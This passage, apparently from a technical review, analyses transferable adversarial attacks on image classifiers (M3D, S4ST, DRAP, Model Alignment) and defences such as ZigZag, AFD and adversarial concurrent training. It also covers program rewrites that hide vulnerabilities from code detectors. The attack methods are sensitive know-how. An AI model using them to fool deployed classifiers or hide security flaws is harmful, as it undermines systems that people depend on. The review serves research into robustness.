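Zhao and colleagues also scaled up the perturbations and classified them without the original images. When the substitutes were ResNet50 networks, VGG19 assigned 45.62% of M3D's perturbations to the target class, compared with 25.02% of TTP's. This suggests that M3D produces patterns that other networks associate with the target class. But the patterns still depend on the substitute. With VGG19 substitutes, VGG19 assigned 78.78% of the perturbations to the target class, while ResNet50 assigned only 17.62% to it.

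Zhao and colleagues tried 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns ten labels per image. The target class or a related label appeared for 23% to 61% of the images, depending on the target, compared with 0% to 26% for TTP.

### How much the disagreement contributes

M3D differs from earlier generative attacks in several ways, so Zhao and colleagues also trained two reduced versions. One uses a single fixed ResNet50 as the substitute. The other uses two ResNet50 networks that continue training on clean images, without the discrepancy loss.

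| Unseen model | One fixed model | Two trainable models | Two trainable models with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 71.26% | 76.86% | 92.41% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.73% | 85.07% | 94.39% |
| ResNet152 | 78.36% | 79.51% | 93.85% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 78.88% | 80.19% | 93.87% |
| ResNet50 trained on stylised images | 24.18% | 31.48% | 65.36% |

The stylised images are ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles, so a network trained on them has to rely more on shape than on texture. The discrepancy loss raised the success rate by 34 percentage points on this network and by 9 to 16 points on the four ordinary networks. On the ordinary networks, replacing one fixed model with two trainable ones added only 1 to 6 points. Without the discrepancy loss, M3D's success rates are close to TTP's, so this loss accounts for most of M3D's advantage over TTP.

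Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain, from the second trainable model, to the use of an ensemble. But those two models start almost identical and train on the same clean images, and nothing in the training encourages them to differ. Part of the gain could instead come from letting the classifiers change during training, which makes it harder for the generator to fit the details of a fixed network. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it changed the number of models and whether they were trainable at the same time.

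It also added the discrepancy loss to the generator's and classifiers' updates at the same time. If the inequality above is a good guide, using the loss only in the classifiers' update should work nearly as well. Training a single classifier to avoid the target class on perturbed images might also produce much of the gain, in which case disagreement between two models would not be essential. Zhao and colleagues tested neither alternative. They ran the ablation only with ResNet50 and give no results from repeated training runs. The effect of the discrepancy loss is large and consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1-point differences could be.

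### Models trained to resist attacks

Zhao and colleagues took the generators they had trained with ordinary ResNet50 networks and tested them on ResNet50 networks trained to be more robust. Some of these networks were trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image to prepare a network for ordinary corruption such as blur. Others were adversarially trained to resist perturbations with a maximum norm of 0.5 or 1, on the scale from 0 to 255.

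| Training of the unseen ResNet50 | TTP, budget 16 | M3D, budget 16 | M3D, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 73.09% | 90.09% | 94.26% |
| Stylised images | 30.17% | 65.36% | 81.71% |
| Adversarial, norm up to 0.5 | 4.63% | 7.82% | 65.20% |
| Adversarial, norm up to 1 | 0.56% | 0.85% | 22.84% |

They conclude that their perturbations are robust to "popular defense mechanisms". The perturbations are robust to training on altered or stylised images, but not to adversarial training. Networks trained against changes of at most 1 almost completely stopped a targeted attack that allowed changes of up to 16. Both substitutes start from an ordinary network, and the discrepancy loss doesn't teach them to keep the true label on perturbed images, so there is little reason to expect them to represent a network that has learned to do this.

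A targeted attack that fails to produce its target class can still cause errors. Liu and colleagues tested their S4ST attack on an adversarially trained ResNet50 of the same kind, with a norm of up to 1. The attack produced the target class on only 2.2% of images but made 31.0% of the previously correct predictions incorrect.

### The discrepancy that nobody measured

Zhao and colleagues don't report the value of $\mathcal{L}_d$ during training or how often the two classifiers predict different labels. They also don't report the classifiers' accuracy on clean images after training, so it is unclear whether the pair stayed within the class of accurate models that the theory assumes. They don't test whether generators with a lower discrepancy transfer better. Their ablation shows that training with the discrepancy loss improves transfer, but not that the improvement comes from reducing the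 maximum model discrepancy.

The published success rates limit how much particular networks could have disagreed. By the triangle inequality, the rate at which two networks disagree lies between the difference and the sum of their failure rates.

| Models compared | Attack | Failure on substitute architecture | Failure on unseen model | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 and VGG19 | TTP | 2.98% | 21.85% | 18.87% to 24.83% |
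| ResNet50 and VGG19 | M3D | 1.67% | 7.59% | 5.92% to 9.26% |
| VGG19 and ResNet152 | TTP | 1.46% | 72.82% | 71.36% to 74.28% |
| VGG19 and ResNet152 | M3D | 0.78% | 31.59% | 30.81% to 32.37% |

Each pair of networks disagreed less than half as often on M3D's images as on TTP's. But any attack that made both networks output the target class so often would produce the same result, so this isn't evidence for the mechanism.

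The last row also shows that the maximum discrepancy remained high. It is at least 30.81% on these images for any model class that contains VGG19 and ResNet152. If the two trained copies of VGG19 disagreed on less than 30.81% of these images by the end, their disagreement rate was an underestimate of the maximum discrepancy.

One could test the theory directly by training several generators with different weights on the discrepancy loss, then using newly trained pairs of classifiers to estimate the discrepancy on each generator's images. If the theory explains M3D's success, then among generators with equal success on the substitutes, those whose images cause the least disagreement should transfer best. If success on the substitutes weren't equal, a correlation between low disagreement and transfer could simply reflect that some generators attack every model better.

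### An independent benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues compared M3D with TTP and AIM, a generative attack that also uses an image related to the target class. They tested all three on eight ordinary networks and five defences, with a perturbation budget of 16.

| Model or defence | AIM | TTP | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% | 71.1% | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 51.6% | 71.8% | 89.2% |
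| Inception-v3 | 15.7% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 12.2% | 8.0% | 32.5% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 24.6% | 30.5% | 60.5% |
| HGD (denoising) | 30.3% | 57.8% | 80.2% |
| Adversarial training | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion purification) | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 23.2% | 29.9% | 46.8% |

HGD uses a network that removes noise before classification. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which also removes much of the perturbation.

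The benchmark confirms that M3D is better than TTP, but the overall average combines very different results. On the seven ordinary networks other than ResNet-50, M3D averages 61.9% and TTP 36.6%. On the four defences other than HGD, neither attack exceeds 3.5%. Wang and colleagues take M3D's lead as a sign that reducing the discrepancy between substitutes improves transfer, but they compared complete attacks, so the ablation is better evidence for this claim.

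M3D's success rates are lower in the benchmark than in the original paper, mainly because the original tests with ordinary networks included no transformers, Inception networks or purification defences. The rates are close on comparable networks, with M3D reaching 92.41% on VGG19 in the original paper and 89.2% on VGG-16 in the benchmark.

The result on ResNet-50 needs another explanation. Zhao and colleagues reported 98.33%, ten points more than the benchmark did. In the benchmark, M3D did slightly worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. The benchmark may have used different ResNet-50 weights from those the generators trained with. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard software library, are more robust because of stronger data augmentation, and they recommend using them. The code from Zhao and colleagues specifies a version of torchvision from 2020.

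The images also differ. The benchmark uses 1,000 images, each with its own target class, and shrinks them from 299 to 224 pixels a side. The original study used the 50,000 validation images and probably ten target classes. Wang and colleagues also advise saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing them, which rounds every value to a whole number and may weaken an attack slightly. No one has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

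Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks from different categories may be misleading, since an attacker can combine them. For example, L2T, which transforms the image while it searches for a perturbation, averages 56.6% in the same benchmark, ten points more than M3D. But L2T optimises each image separately over 300 steps, while M3D trains a generator in advance and then needs one pass per image. An attacker could also use transformations like L2T's when training that generator.

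### Later comparisons

Liu and colleagues compared attacks across categories. They used ResNet-50 as the substitute architecture, with 1,000 images and ten target classes, and tested the attacks on 15 unseen models.

| Attack | Five convolutional networks | Five vision transformers | Five robustly trained networks | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 53.6% | 26.0% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| M3D | 80.7% | 58.7% | 52.0% | 63.8% |
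| S4ST | 93.3% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 77.7% |

M3D again beat TTP by a wide margin, but S4ST did better still. S4ST needs no generator or training images. At each step it randomly rescales the image or blocks of it, and makes other changes such as flips and colour adjustments, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the same image. This also makes the attack less likely to fit the details of one network, without using a second classifier.

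M3D's success rate depended heavily on the test set. It was 60.8% on ViT here but 32.5% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, while TTP's rates were 30.0% and 8.0%. M3D outperformed TTP in both cases, so its lead is much better established than any particular success rate.

S4ST also changed the images more than M3D did. Every attack could change each pixel value by at most 16, but the average L2 norm, which measures the size of the change over the whole image, was 23.56 for S4ST and 19.20 for M3D. Some of S4ST's advantage may come from making larger changes within the same limit.

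Liu and colleagues object that M3D trains on images from the same dataset as the unseen models, and an attacker might not have those images. The objection to the training images is fair, although S4ST's substitute model had also learned from ImageNet. An earlier paper on S4ST, *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), also found that the method beat M3D. That test used the generators Zhao and colleagues had released, so poor retraining can't explain M3D's lower score.

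DRA, another attack, succeeded much more often than both on adversarially trained networks. It fine-tunes the substitute model so that the model's gradients better follow the distribution of the data. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a network trained against maximum-norm changes of up to 0.5 assigned the target class to 71.8% of DRA's images, compared with 9.2% for M3D and 28.3% for S4ST. On ConvNeXt, an ordinary convolutional network, DRA succeeded on only 58.3% of images and M3D on 84.0%. Targeted transfer to adversarially trained networks can therefore succeed much more often than it does with M3D, whose low success there may reflect the kind of substitute it trains.

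M3D's other practical weakness is that it needs a separate generator for every target class. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) points out that covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes with four substitute models would take 4,000 TTP generators, and M3D has the same requirement. S4ST takes about 1.45 seconds per image. If training an M3D generator takes ten hours, an attacker would have to perturb roughly 25,000 images towards the same class before the generator saved time over S4ST, ignoring differences in hardware.

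Zhao and colleagues suggested a conditional generator, which takes the target class as an input so that one generator can handle many classes. C-GSP already worked this way, but its success rate averaged only 30.9% in the tests by Liu and colleagues, less than half of M3D's. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents a newer attack for several target classes. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, its success rate on unseen models, averaged over eight target classes, was 16.11% higher than that of CGNC, the previous best attack of this kind. With ResNet-152, it was 5.89% higher.

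## Whether diverse substitute models make attacks transfer better

M3D trains its substitute models to disagree, but most attackers who use several substitutes collect existing networks and attack them together. Researchers have proposed conflicting ways to make these attacks transfer better. Some attacks increase the differences between the substitutes, while others reduce the conflicts between their gradients.

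### The vulnerability-diversity decomposition

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the models an attacker might face as a population and judge a perturbation by its expected loss over that population. The attacker wants this loss to be high. Suppose the true label $y$ is +1 or −1, and a model with parameters $\theta$ outputs $f_\theta(x)$ for the perturbed input $x$. With the squared loss,

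$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[(f_\theta(x)-y)^2\right] = (\bar f(x)-y)^2 + \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[(f_\theta(x)-\bar f(x))^2\right]$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average output. To prove this, write $f_\theta - y$ as $(f_\theta - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$ and square it. The cross term vanishes because $f_\theta - \bar f$ averages to zero.

Yao and colleagues call the loss of the substitutes' average output "vulnerability" and the variance of their outputs "diversity". They define a perturbation's transferability error as the difference between its expected loss and that of the best perturbation within the budget. Raising vulnerability or diversity lowers this error, so they recommend substitutes that are both strong and diverse.

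The advice seems to contradict methods that try to make the substitutes agree. An example with the true label +1 shows why it need not:

| Outputs | Vulnerability | Diversity | Expected loss | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none (all undecided) |
| half +1, half −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | half |
| a quarter +1, the rest −1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 | three quarters |
| all −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | all |

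The loss is 1 when the models are undecided and 2 when they are evenly split, and diversity accounts for the whole difference. But the loss is highest when every model is wrong, which leaves no diversity. If all outputs are +1 or −1 and the perturbation fools a share $q$ of the models, the vulnerability is $4q^2$, the diversity is $4q(1-q)$ and the expected loss is $4q$. Diversity therefore rises until the attack fools half the models and then falls.

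More variance among the substitutes' outputs raises the loss only if their average output stays the same. Attackers benefit from choosing diverse models, because a perturbation that fools very different models is less likely to depend on the details of one. The best perturbation makes those models agree on a wrong answer. Attacks such as SVRE and AdaEA help find it by reducing the differences between the substitutes' gradients, and they don't require similar models. Yao and colleagues explain the conflict as a trade-off in which some methods favour vulnerability and others favour diversity.

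The squared loss can also be misleading. For networks with many classes, Yao and colleagues replace $f_\theta(x)$ with the score of the correct class, which has no upper limit. If half the models output +1 and the other half +5, every model is right, but the expected loss is 8, twice the loss in the last row of the table. They also prove a version for the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. That version avoids the problem because a more confident correct prediction always lowers the loss.

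### Three guidelines and 54 models

The decomposition describes one perturbation on a given population, so it doesn't show which substitutes to choose. To guide that choice, Yao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the transferability error by swapping the roles of models and data in learning theory. The substitutes become the training sample, and the attacker fits the perturbation to them. A perturbation can then overfit, fooling the substitutes but few other models.

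Three guidelines follow from the bound: using more substitutes, making them more diverse, and using less complex ones if the perturbation overfits. Diversity here means statistical independence between the substitutes' parameters, not the variance of their outputs.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for a typical attack. With $N$ independent substitutes and a loss of at most $\beta$, Yao and colleagues give a sampling term of

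$$6\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4\sqrt{2}/\delta)}{N}}$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, this term is larger than $\beta$, the largest possible error, unless the attacker has at least 171 substitutes. The bound also includes a complexity term, and dependence between the substitutes makes the bound even larger.

They trained 54 small networks on each of the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. A separately trained ResNet-18 served as the unseen model. As the attack progressed, the substitutes' loss and the success rate on ResNet-18 both rose. The variance was only about a tenth of the loss. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the variance rose and then fell, as one would expect when an attack fools some of the models at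 first and most of them later.

Yao and colleagues also increased the number of substitutes in a single attack to 18, and the success rate rose on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the variance sometimes fell as they added models, but it was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability term and hardly affected the result. These experiments support using more substitutes, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity, because none compared similar and dissimilar groups of the same size and strength.

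Attacks seemed to work best when the substitutes were moderately complex, and were weakest when the substitutes were very simple. One test varied complexity by limiting the size of the substitutes' weights. The attacked models' average accuracy was 92.05% with the tightest limit, 77.85% with a moderate one and 80.45% with the loosest.

### Comparing models only where the attack already works

The main results of Yao and colleagues assume that the substitutes and the unseen models come from the same distribution. An attacker who has only convolutional networks may face a transformer. Zheng and colleagues therefore use two distributions of models, $P_S$ for the substitutes and $P_T$ for the unseen models. Let $R_S(x)$ and $R_T(x)$ be the shares of each on which the perturbed image $x$ fails as an attack, so that low values are good for the attacker. In its simplest form, the adversarial model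 discrepancy is

$$D_r = \sup_{x:\, R_S(x) \le r} \left| R_T(x) - R_S(x) \right|$$

where $x$ ranges over the permitted perturbations of an image. The restriction leaves only inputs that already fool nearly all the substitutes. Two groups of models can react differently to a failed perturbation without affecting this measure. Zhang and colleagues used a similar idea in domain adaptation when they admitted only classifiers with low source error. Zheng and colleagues restrict the inputs instead of the classifiers.

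By definition, $R_T(x)$ is at most $R_S(x) + D_r$ for any perturbation that meets the restriction, so $D_r$ has the same role here as the maximum model discrepancy in Zhao's bound.

The attacker has only a finite sample of substitutes, so Zheng and colleagues bound $R_S(x)$ as well:

$$R_T(x) \le \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(x+e) + D_r + \text{sampling term}$$

Here $\hat R_S$ is the average on the sampled substitutes, and $e$ is a further small change to the image. The maximum is low only if the attack still works everywhere within a distance $\rho$ of $x$, which makes $x$ a flat minimum of the attack loss. In the earlier threshold example, a point just beyond 0.6 fools the threshold at 0.6, but a tiny move back or a tiny shift of the threshold would undo the attack. A point further beyond 0.6 would still fool the threshold after either change.

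This bound is not a practical guarantee either. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, the sampling term with 200 substitutes is about 15 if $\rho$ equals the budget, far above the loss's maximum of 1. The attacker also can't compute $D_r$ without knowing the unseen models. Zheng and colleagues use the bound as a guide to choosing substitutes that are vulnerable in different ways.

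### The DRAP attack

Zheng and colleagues turned these ideas into an attack called DRAP. They start with five pretrained networks: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, ViT-B, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and XCiT-S, a transformer. They fine-tune each for 40 epochs at a high learning rate and save a copy after every epoch, which gives 200 substitutes.

DRAP then updates the perturbation on one substitute at a time. It first searches for a small further change to the image that weakens the attack on that substitute as much as possible, then updates the perturbation so that the attack works despite this change. DRAP computes a separate change for each substitute because the one that most weakens the attack on one model may have little effect on another.

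Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on 31 unseen models, with a budget of 4 for untargeted attacks and 16 for targeted ones. SIA, which applies different transformations to different parts of the image, was the strongest earlier attack overall in both tests. The transformer rows include networks with a similar overall design.

| Unseen models | SIA, untargeted | DRAP, untargeted | SIA, targeted | DRAP, targeted |
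|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 82.9% | 80.3% | 62.0% | 77.6% |
| Transformers | 49.2% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 56.4% |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 17.5% | 24.9% | 0.1% | 13.4% |
| Transformers, adversarially trained | 12.8% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| All 31 | 45.1% | 46.2% | 29.4% | 43.5% |

DRAP's small lead in untargeted attacks comes entirely from adversarially trained models. Its targeted attacks outperformed the other attacks on every group of models. The comparison is uneven because the other attacks used only the five original networks.

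All the attacks had adversarially trained substitutes, but SIA's targeted perturbations almost never fooled unseen models of that kind. AdaEA's fooled them on 13.3% of images for convolutional networks and 11.4% for transformers, nearly the same rates as DRAP's. Including an adversarially trained model among the substitutes is therefore not enough to make an attack transfer to others. An attack that averages the substitutes' scores can improve the average by fooling the easy models more thoroughly, which may explain SIA's result.

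An ablation separated the effect of flatness from that of diversity. Without the search for flat minima, DRAP's untargeted success rate fell from 46.1% to 43.6%. When Zheng and colleagues combined DRAP with other attacks, removing this search lowered the success rate by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

They also removed each type of substitute in turn and measured success on unseen models of the same type:

| Type removed | All types | Without this type | Drop, in points |
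|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 80.3% | 47.8% | 32.5 |
| Transformers | 42.6% | 35.2% | 7.4 |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 24.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |
| Transformers, adversarially trained | 20.2% | 16.6% | 3.6 |

Removing only half the substitutes of a type made little difference, so having some models of each type mattered more than having many. Using more saved versions of each network also helped, and using all 40 gave the best result.

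### Ensemble attacks in an independent benchmark

Wang and colleagues also compared untargeted ensemble attacks in their benchmark. The substitutes were ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. These four are also among the 13 models and defences tested, so the last column below shows the average recalculated for the other nine.

| Attack | All 13 | The nine that were not substitutes |
|---|---|---|
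| ResNet-50 alone | 38.3% | 27.7% |
| Four substitutes with equal weights | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| Bayesian sampling (MBA) | 74.1% | 63.0% |

Using four substitutes instead of one nearly doubled the success rate on the nine. The added networks have different architectures, so the gain could come from their number, their diversity or both.

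Of the four methods with adaptive weights or gradient adjustments that Wang and colleagues cite, only AdaEA beats equal weighting, by 0.3 points, and CWA is seven points worse. These results don't support their conclusion that such methods do better than equal weighting. Reducing the conflicts between gradients did not reliably improve transfer here.

MBA uses a single fine-tuning run to estimate a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over a network's parameters, and then draws many substitutes from it. It was nearly 11 points better than equal weighting on the nine models and defences. This result fits the recommendation to use many varied substitutes, but fine-tuning also changes the networks, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of variety.

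A single fine-tuned substitute can be far more effective than four ordinary ones. DRA, which did well against adversarially trained networks in the earlier comparison, uses one fine-tuned ResNet-50 here and averages 86.4% in the same benchmark and 82.2% on the nine.

### Reducing the divergence between two models

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, train a substitute to agree with another model, rather than training substitutes to disagree. They fine-tune the substitute on ordinary training images for one epoch to reduce the KL divergence between its outputs and those of an independently trained "witness" model. They then attack the aligned substitute alone.

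They compared this with attacking the original substitute and the witness together. The figures are error rates on unseen models:

| Substitutes | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.88% | 75.89% | 49.56% | 28.96% |
| ResNet50 and ResNet18 | 75.90% | 85.36% | 60.11% | 27.10% |
| ResNet50 aligned with ResNet18 | 90.60% | 92.51% | 71.42% | 49.12% |
| Two ResNet50s and two ResNet18s | 92.95% | 98.32% | 78.61% | 41.77% |
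| Two aligned ResNet50s | 96.09% | 98.71% | 84.65% | 57.30% |

The aligned model beat the pair it came from on all four networks, and two aligned models beat an ensemble of four. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has similar results. In it, Model Alignment with one ResNet-50 averages 66.1%. Its average on the nine models and defences is 54.6%, slightly higher than the equally weighted ensemble's.

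The gain from alignment depends heavily on the choice of witness. In tests at a budget of 4, aligning ResNet50 with ResNet18 raised the error rate on VGG19 by 24.38 points, but aligning it with the larger ResNet101 raised it by only 3.61. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models have less capacity for features specific to one network, so aligning with them moves the substitute toward features that most models share.

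Aligning ResNet50 with the transformer ViT-B/16 weakened the attack, lowering the error rate on VGG19 by 10.04 points and slightly lowering it on ViT-B/16 itself. Aligning ViT-B/16 with the convolutional network DenseNet121 strengthened it, raising the error rate on DenseNet121 from 21.96% to 39.64%. A very different second model can therefore help or harm transfer, depending on what the substitute can learn from it.

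Alignment may work because it smooths the substitute's loss surface, rather than because it reduces disagreement. The witness's outputs are probabilities spread over several classes, and training on such soft labels makes the loss surface smoother. After alignment, the average size of ResNet50's gradient on perturbed images fell from 0.453 to 0.171. Perturbations made on the smoother model were also at flatter points of the loss, which DRAP seeks by a different method. Ma and colleagues warn that longer alignment can overfit the substitute to its witness and reduce the gain, so they recommend stopping early or using several witnesses.

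Model Alignment also reduces differences on clean images, whereas M3D increases them on perturbed ones, so the success of one doesn't contradict the success of the other.

### When more disagreement helps

Suppose an attacker weights $m$ types of substitute model equally, and the perturbations fail at an average rate $R$ across them. Because failure rates cannot be negative, the rate on any one type is at most $mR$. With five types and an average failure rate of 4%, the attack fails at most 20% of the time on any one type. If the unseen model comes from one of these types, its expected failure rate has the same limit, however much the types disagree on other inputs.

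Adding another type extends this limit to more unseen models, but only if the attacker can keep the average failure rate low. If the attack never works on one of the five types, the average is at least 20% and the limit is 100%. The resistant type may also steer the search away from perturbations that would have fooled the others.

More disagreement among substitute models helps attacks transfer when the substitutes are accurate and resemble the models the attacker may face, and when a single perturbation within the budget can still fool them all. It helps little if the attack fools only the easy substitutes, or if the substitutes differ in ways that no likely unseen model shares.

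The best evidence that disagreement itself improves transfer is the M3D ablation, which changed only the discrepancy loss, whereas most ensemble studies change several things at once. DRA and Model Alignment show that an attacker can also improve transfer greatly with a single substitute at attack time.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that an attacker limited to a few substitutes mix ordinary and adversarially trained models before mixing architectures. In their tests, removing the ordinary substitutes hardly affected success on adversarially trained models, and vice versa, so neither kind can replace the other. Covering different architectures was easier, since ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, worked about as well alone as separate convolutional and transformer substitutes.

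## Training features on which classifiers agree under attack

A transfer attacker changes the perturbations until disagreeing classifiers agree on a wrong label. A defender can instead change the features that classifiers receive so that accurate classifiers cannot disagree on perturbed inputs. By Ben-David's bound, a classifier that is accurate on clean data stays fairly accurate under attack if the divergence between clean and perturbed features and the joint error are both small. Unlike developers in ordinary domain adaptation, the defender knows the correct labels of the perturbed inputs, because they made those inputs themselves.

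### Two classifiers for rewritten programs

In *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, Li, Tang and colleagues built such a defence, ZigZag, for networks that look for security flaws in source code. An attacker who wants to hide a flaw can't add noise to a program, because the altered version still has to run, do the same thing and contain the flaw. The researchers used eight automatic rewrites from a tool called Tigress, one of which splits a function in two and turns its "for" loops into "while" loops. Experts spent about 105 hours checking 200 rewritten programs and confirmed that the flaws remained.

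The researchers took 6,803 C programs, each either vulnerable or patched, from two public databases and used 80% of them for training. One of the four detectors they tested, SySeVR, examines short groups of related statements. It missed 9.9% of the vulnerable examples in the original test programs and 68.1% when the test included the rewritten versions.

ZigZag adapts Saito's three steps:

1. Train a feature extractor and two classifiers, with different starting values, to label the original programs.
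2. Freeze the extractor. Find the rewritten programs that at least one classifier mislabels, and train the classifiers to disagree on them while they still label the originals correctly.
3. Freeze the classifiers. Change the extractor so that the two give similar outputs on all the rewritten programs.

ZigZag then repeats steps 2 and 3, eight times for SySeVR. Unlike ZigZag, Saito's method also repeats step 1, which keeps training the extractor on labelled data.

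The third step doesn't use labels either. Suppose a program is vulnerable, the two classifiers estimate the probability of this at 0.7 and 0.3, and the detector raises an alarm above 0.4. Features that bring both estimates to 0.7 reduce the difference just as much as features that bring both to 0.3. In the second case both classifiers are wrong, so the next round selects the program again and pushes the two estimates apart. The labels therefore influence the features only through step 2, where they affect which programs are chosen and how the classifiers are trained.

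The defender used only three of the eight rewrites in training. The results below are for SySeVR on original and rewritten test programs together:

| Training | Missed vulnerabilities | False alarms | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs only | 68.1% | 19.9% | 2.5 hours |
| Ordinary adversarial training | about 32% | about 16% | 4.7 hours |
| ZigZag | 19.2% | 8.4% | 11.5 hours |

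Ordinary adversarial training, which adds the rewritten programs to the training set, accounts for almost three quarters of the reduction in missed vulnerabilities. ZigZag contributes the rest, and more than half of the reduction in false alarms. ZigZag also has a second classifier and trains more than twice as long, so these gains can't all be credited to disagreement.

The defence also worked against rewrites not used in training. SySeVR with ZigZag missed 19% to 22% of vulnerabilities under the five new rewrites, compared with 16% to 20% under the three used in training. But all eight rewrites come from the same tool and may leave similar traces in the code.

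These averages also understate what an attacker could do, because the test applied each rewrite to every program instead of choosing the best one for each. The researchers found 19 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL that rewriting could hide from the original SySeVR. ZigZag detected each of the 19 in at least one rewritten form but missed 12 of them in another, so an attacker who could choose the rewrite would succeed on those 12.

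Later research has mostly studied detectors based on language models, and rewriting programs still works against many of them. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports an average performance loss of 15.8% when an attacker negates branch conditions. UniXCoder, a pretrained model of code, lost only 0.1% on average across the rewrites, so a detector can withstand simple rewrites without a disagreeing pair of classifiers. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), rewriting the programs in one dataset instead made a detector find more of the flaws but also raise a larger share of false alarms. *HogVul* (2026) uses a black-box attack that generates adversarial code rather than relying on fixed rewrites, and it increased the share of missed vulnerabilities on all three datasets tested.

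No one appears to have published an attack designed to fool both of ZigZag's classifiers. ZigZag's results also rest on a dataset that its developers assembled, and Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are We Learning the Right Features?* that published results for deep-learning detectors often can't be reproduced on other datasets or unseen samples.

### A discriminator in place of the pair

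*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) applied the same theory to images. Its method, AFD, replaces the disagreeing pair with a discriminator, a network that predicts from an image's features whether the image is clean or perturbed. Disagreement between any two classifiers can also be used to make this prediction, so the accuracy of the best possible discriminator sets an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence, provided the discriminator is flexible enough to represent every such pair's disagreements. The estimated divergence is zero if the discriminator does no better than chance.

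Each training round perturbs a batch of images and then makes three updates. The first trains the extractor and classifier to label the clean images; the classifier never trains on perturbed ones. The second trains the discriminator to distinguish the features of clean images from those of perturbed images. The third changes the extractor so that the discriminator classifies perturbed images as clean.

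The discriminator also receives each image's true label, so it can detect when the extractor matches the two distributions by swapping the features of different classes.

Bashivan and colleagues checked whether the estimated divergence predicts the damage from an attack. They trained a discriminator on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack much like I-FGSM, at a budget of about 8. As they varied the budget, the estimated divergence closely followed the gap between the error rates on perturbed and clean images. The discriminator's estimates also followed the gap for types of attack that weren't used in its training.

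This is a direct measurement, and Zhao and colleagues made none like it for M3D. However, a larger budget changes the features more and causes more errors, so the two quantities would rise together even if reducing the divergence didn't improve robustness. A stronger test would compare networks with different divergences under the same attack.

The accuracy results are mixed. The table below compares three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of an image. The AFD row shows the better of two versions.

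| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| AFD | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

AFD was more accurate than TRADES and adversarial training under PGD, but six points less accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack. AFD's accuracy fell by 22 points between the two attacks, compared with 10 for TRADES and 4 for adversarial training, so PGD had missed many of AFD's errors. TRADES also beat AFD by about three points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, AFD was slightly ahead of both other methods.

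The sum that AFD minimises is not a guaranteed upper bound on the adversarial error, because a trained discriminator can miss differences that a better one would detect, and AFD's discriminator is trained only on perturbations that PGD produces. Bashivan and colleagues expected AFD to work better than adversarial training against new attacks, reasoning that AFD minimises an upper bound whereas adversarial training minimises only the errors that its own attack finds. The AutoAttack results suggest that the lack of a guarantee matters in practice.

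### A natural model and a robust model

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, trained two complete networks together. The natural model, $F$, learns to label clean images, and the robust model, $G$, learns to label perturbed ones. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the attack looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$-(1-\alpha)\ln G_y(x+\delta) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(F(x)\,\|\,G(x+\delta)\right)$$

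where $G_y$ is the probability that the robust model gives to the true label and KL is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Each network then trains on the labels and on the other network's outputs, with the same weight $\alpha$. After training, the developer keeps only the robust model.

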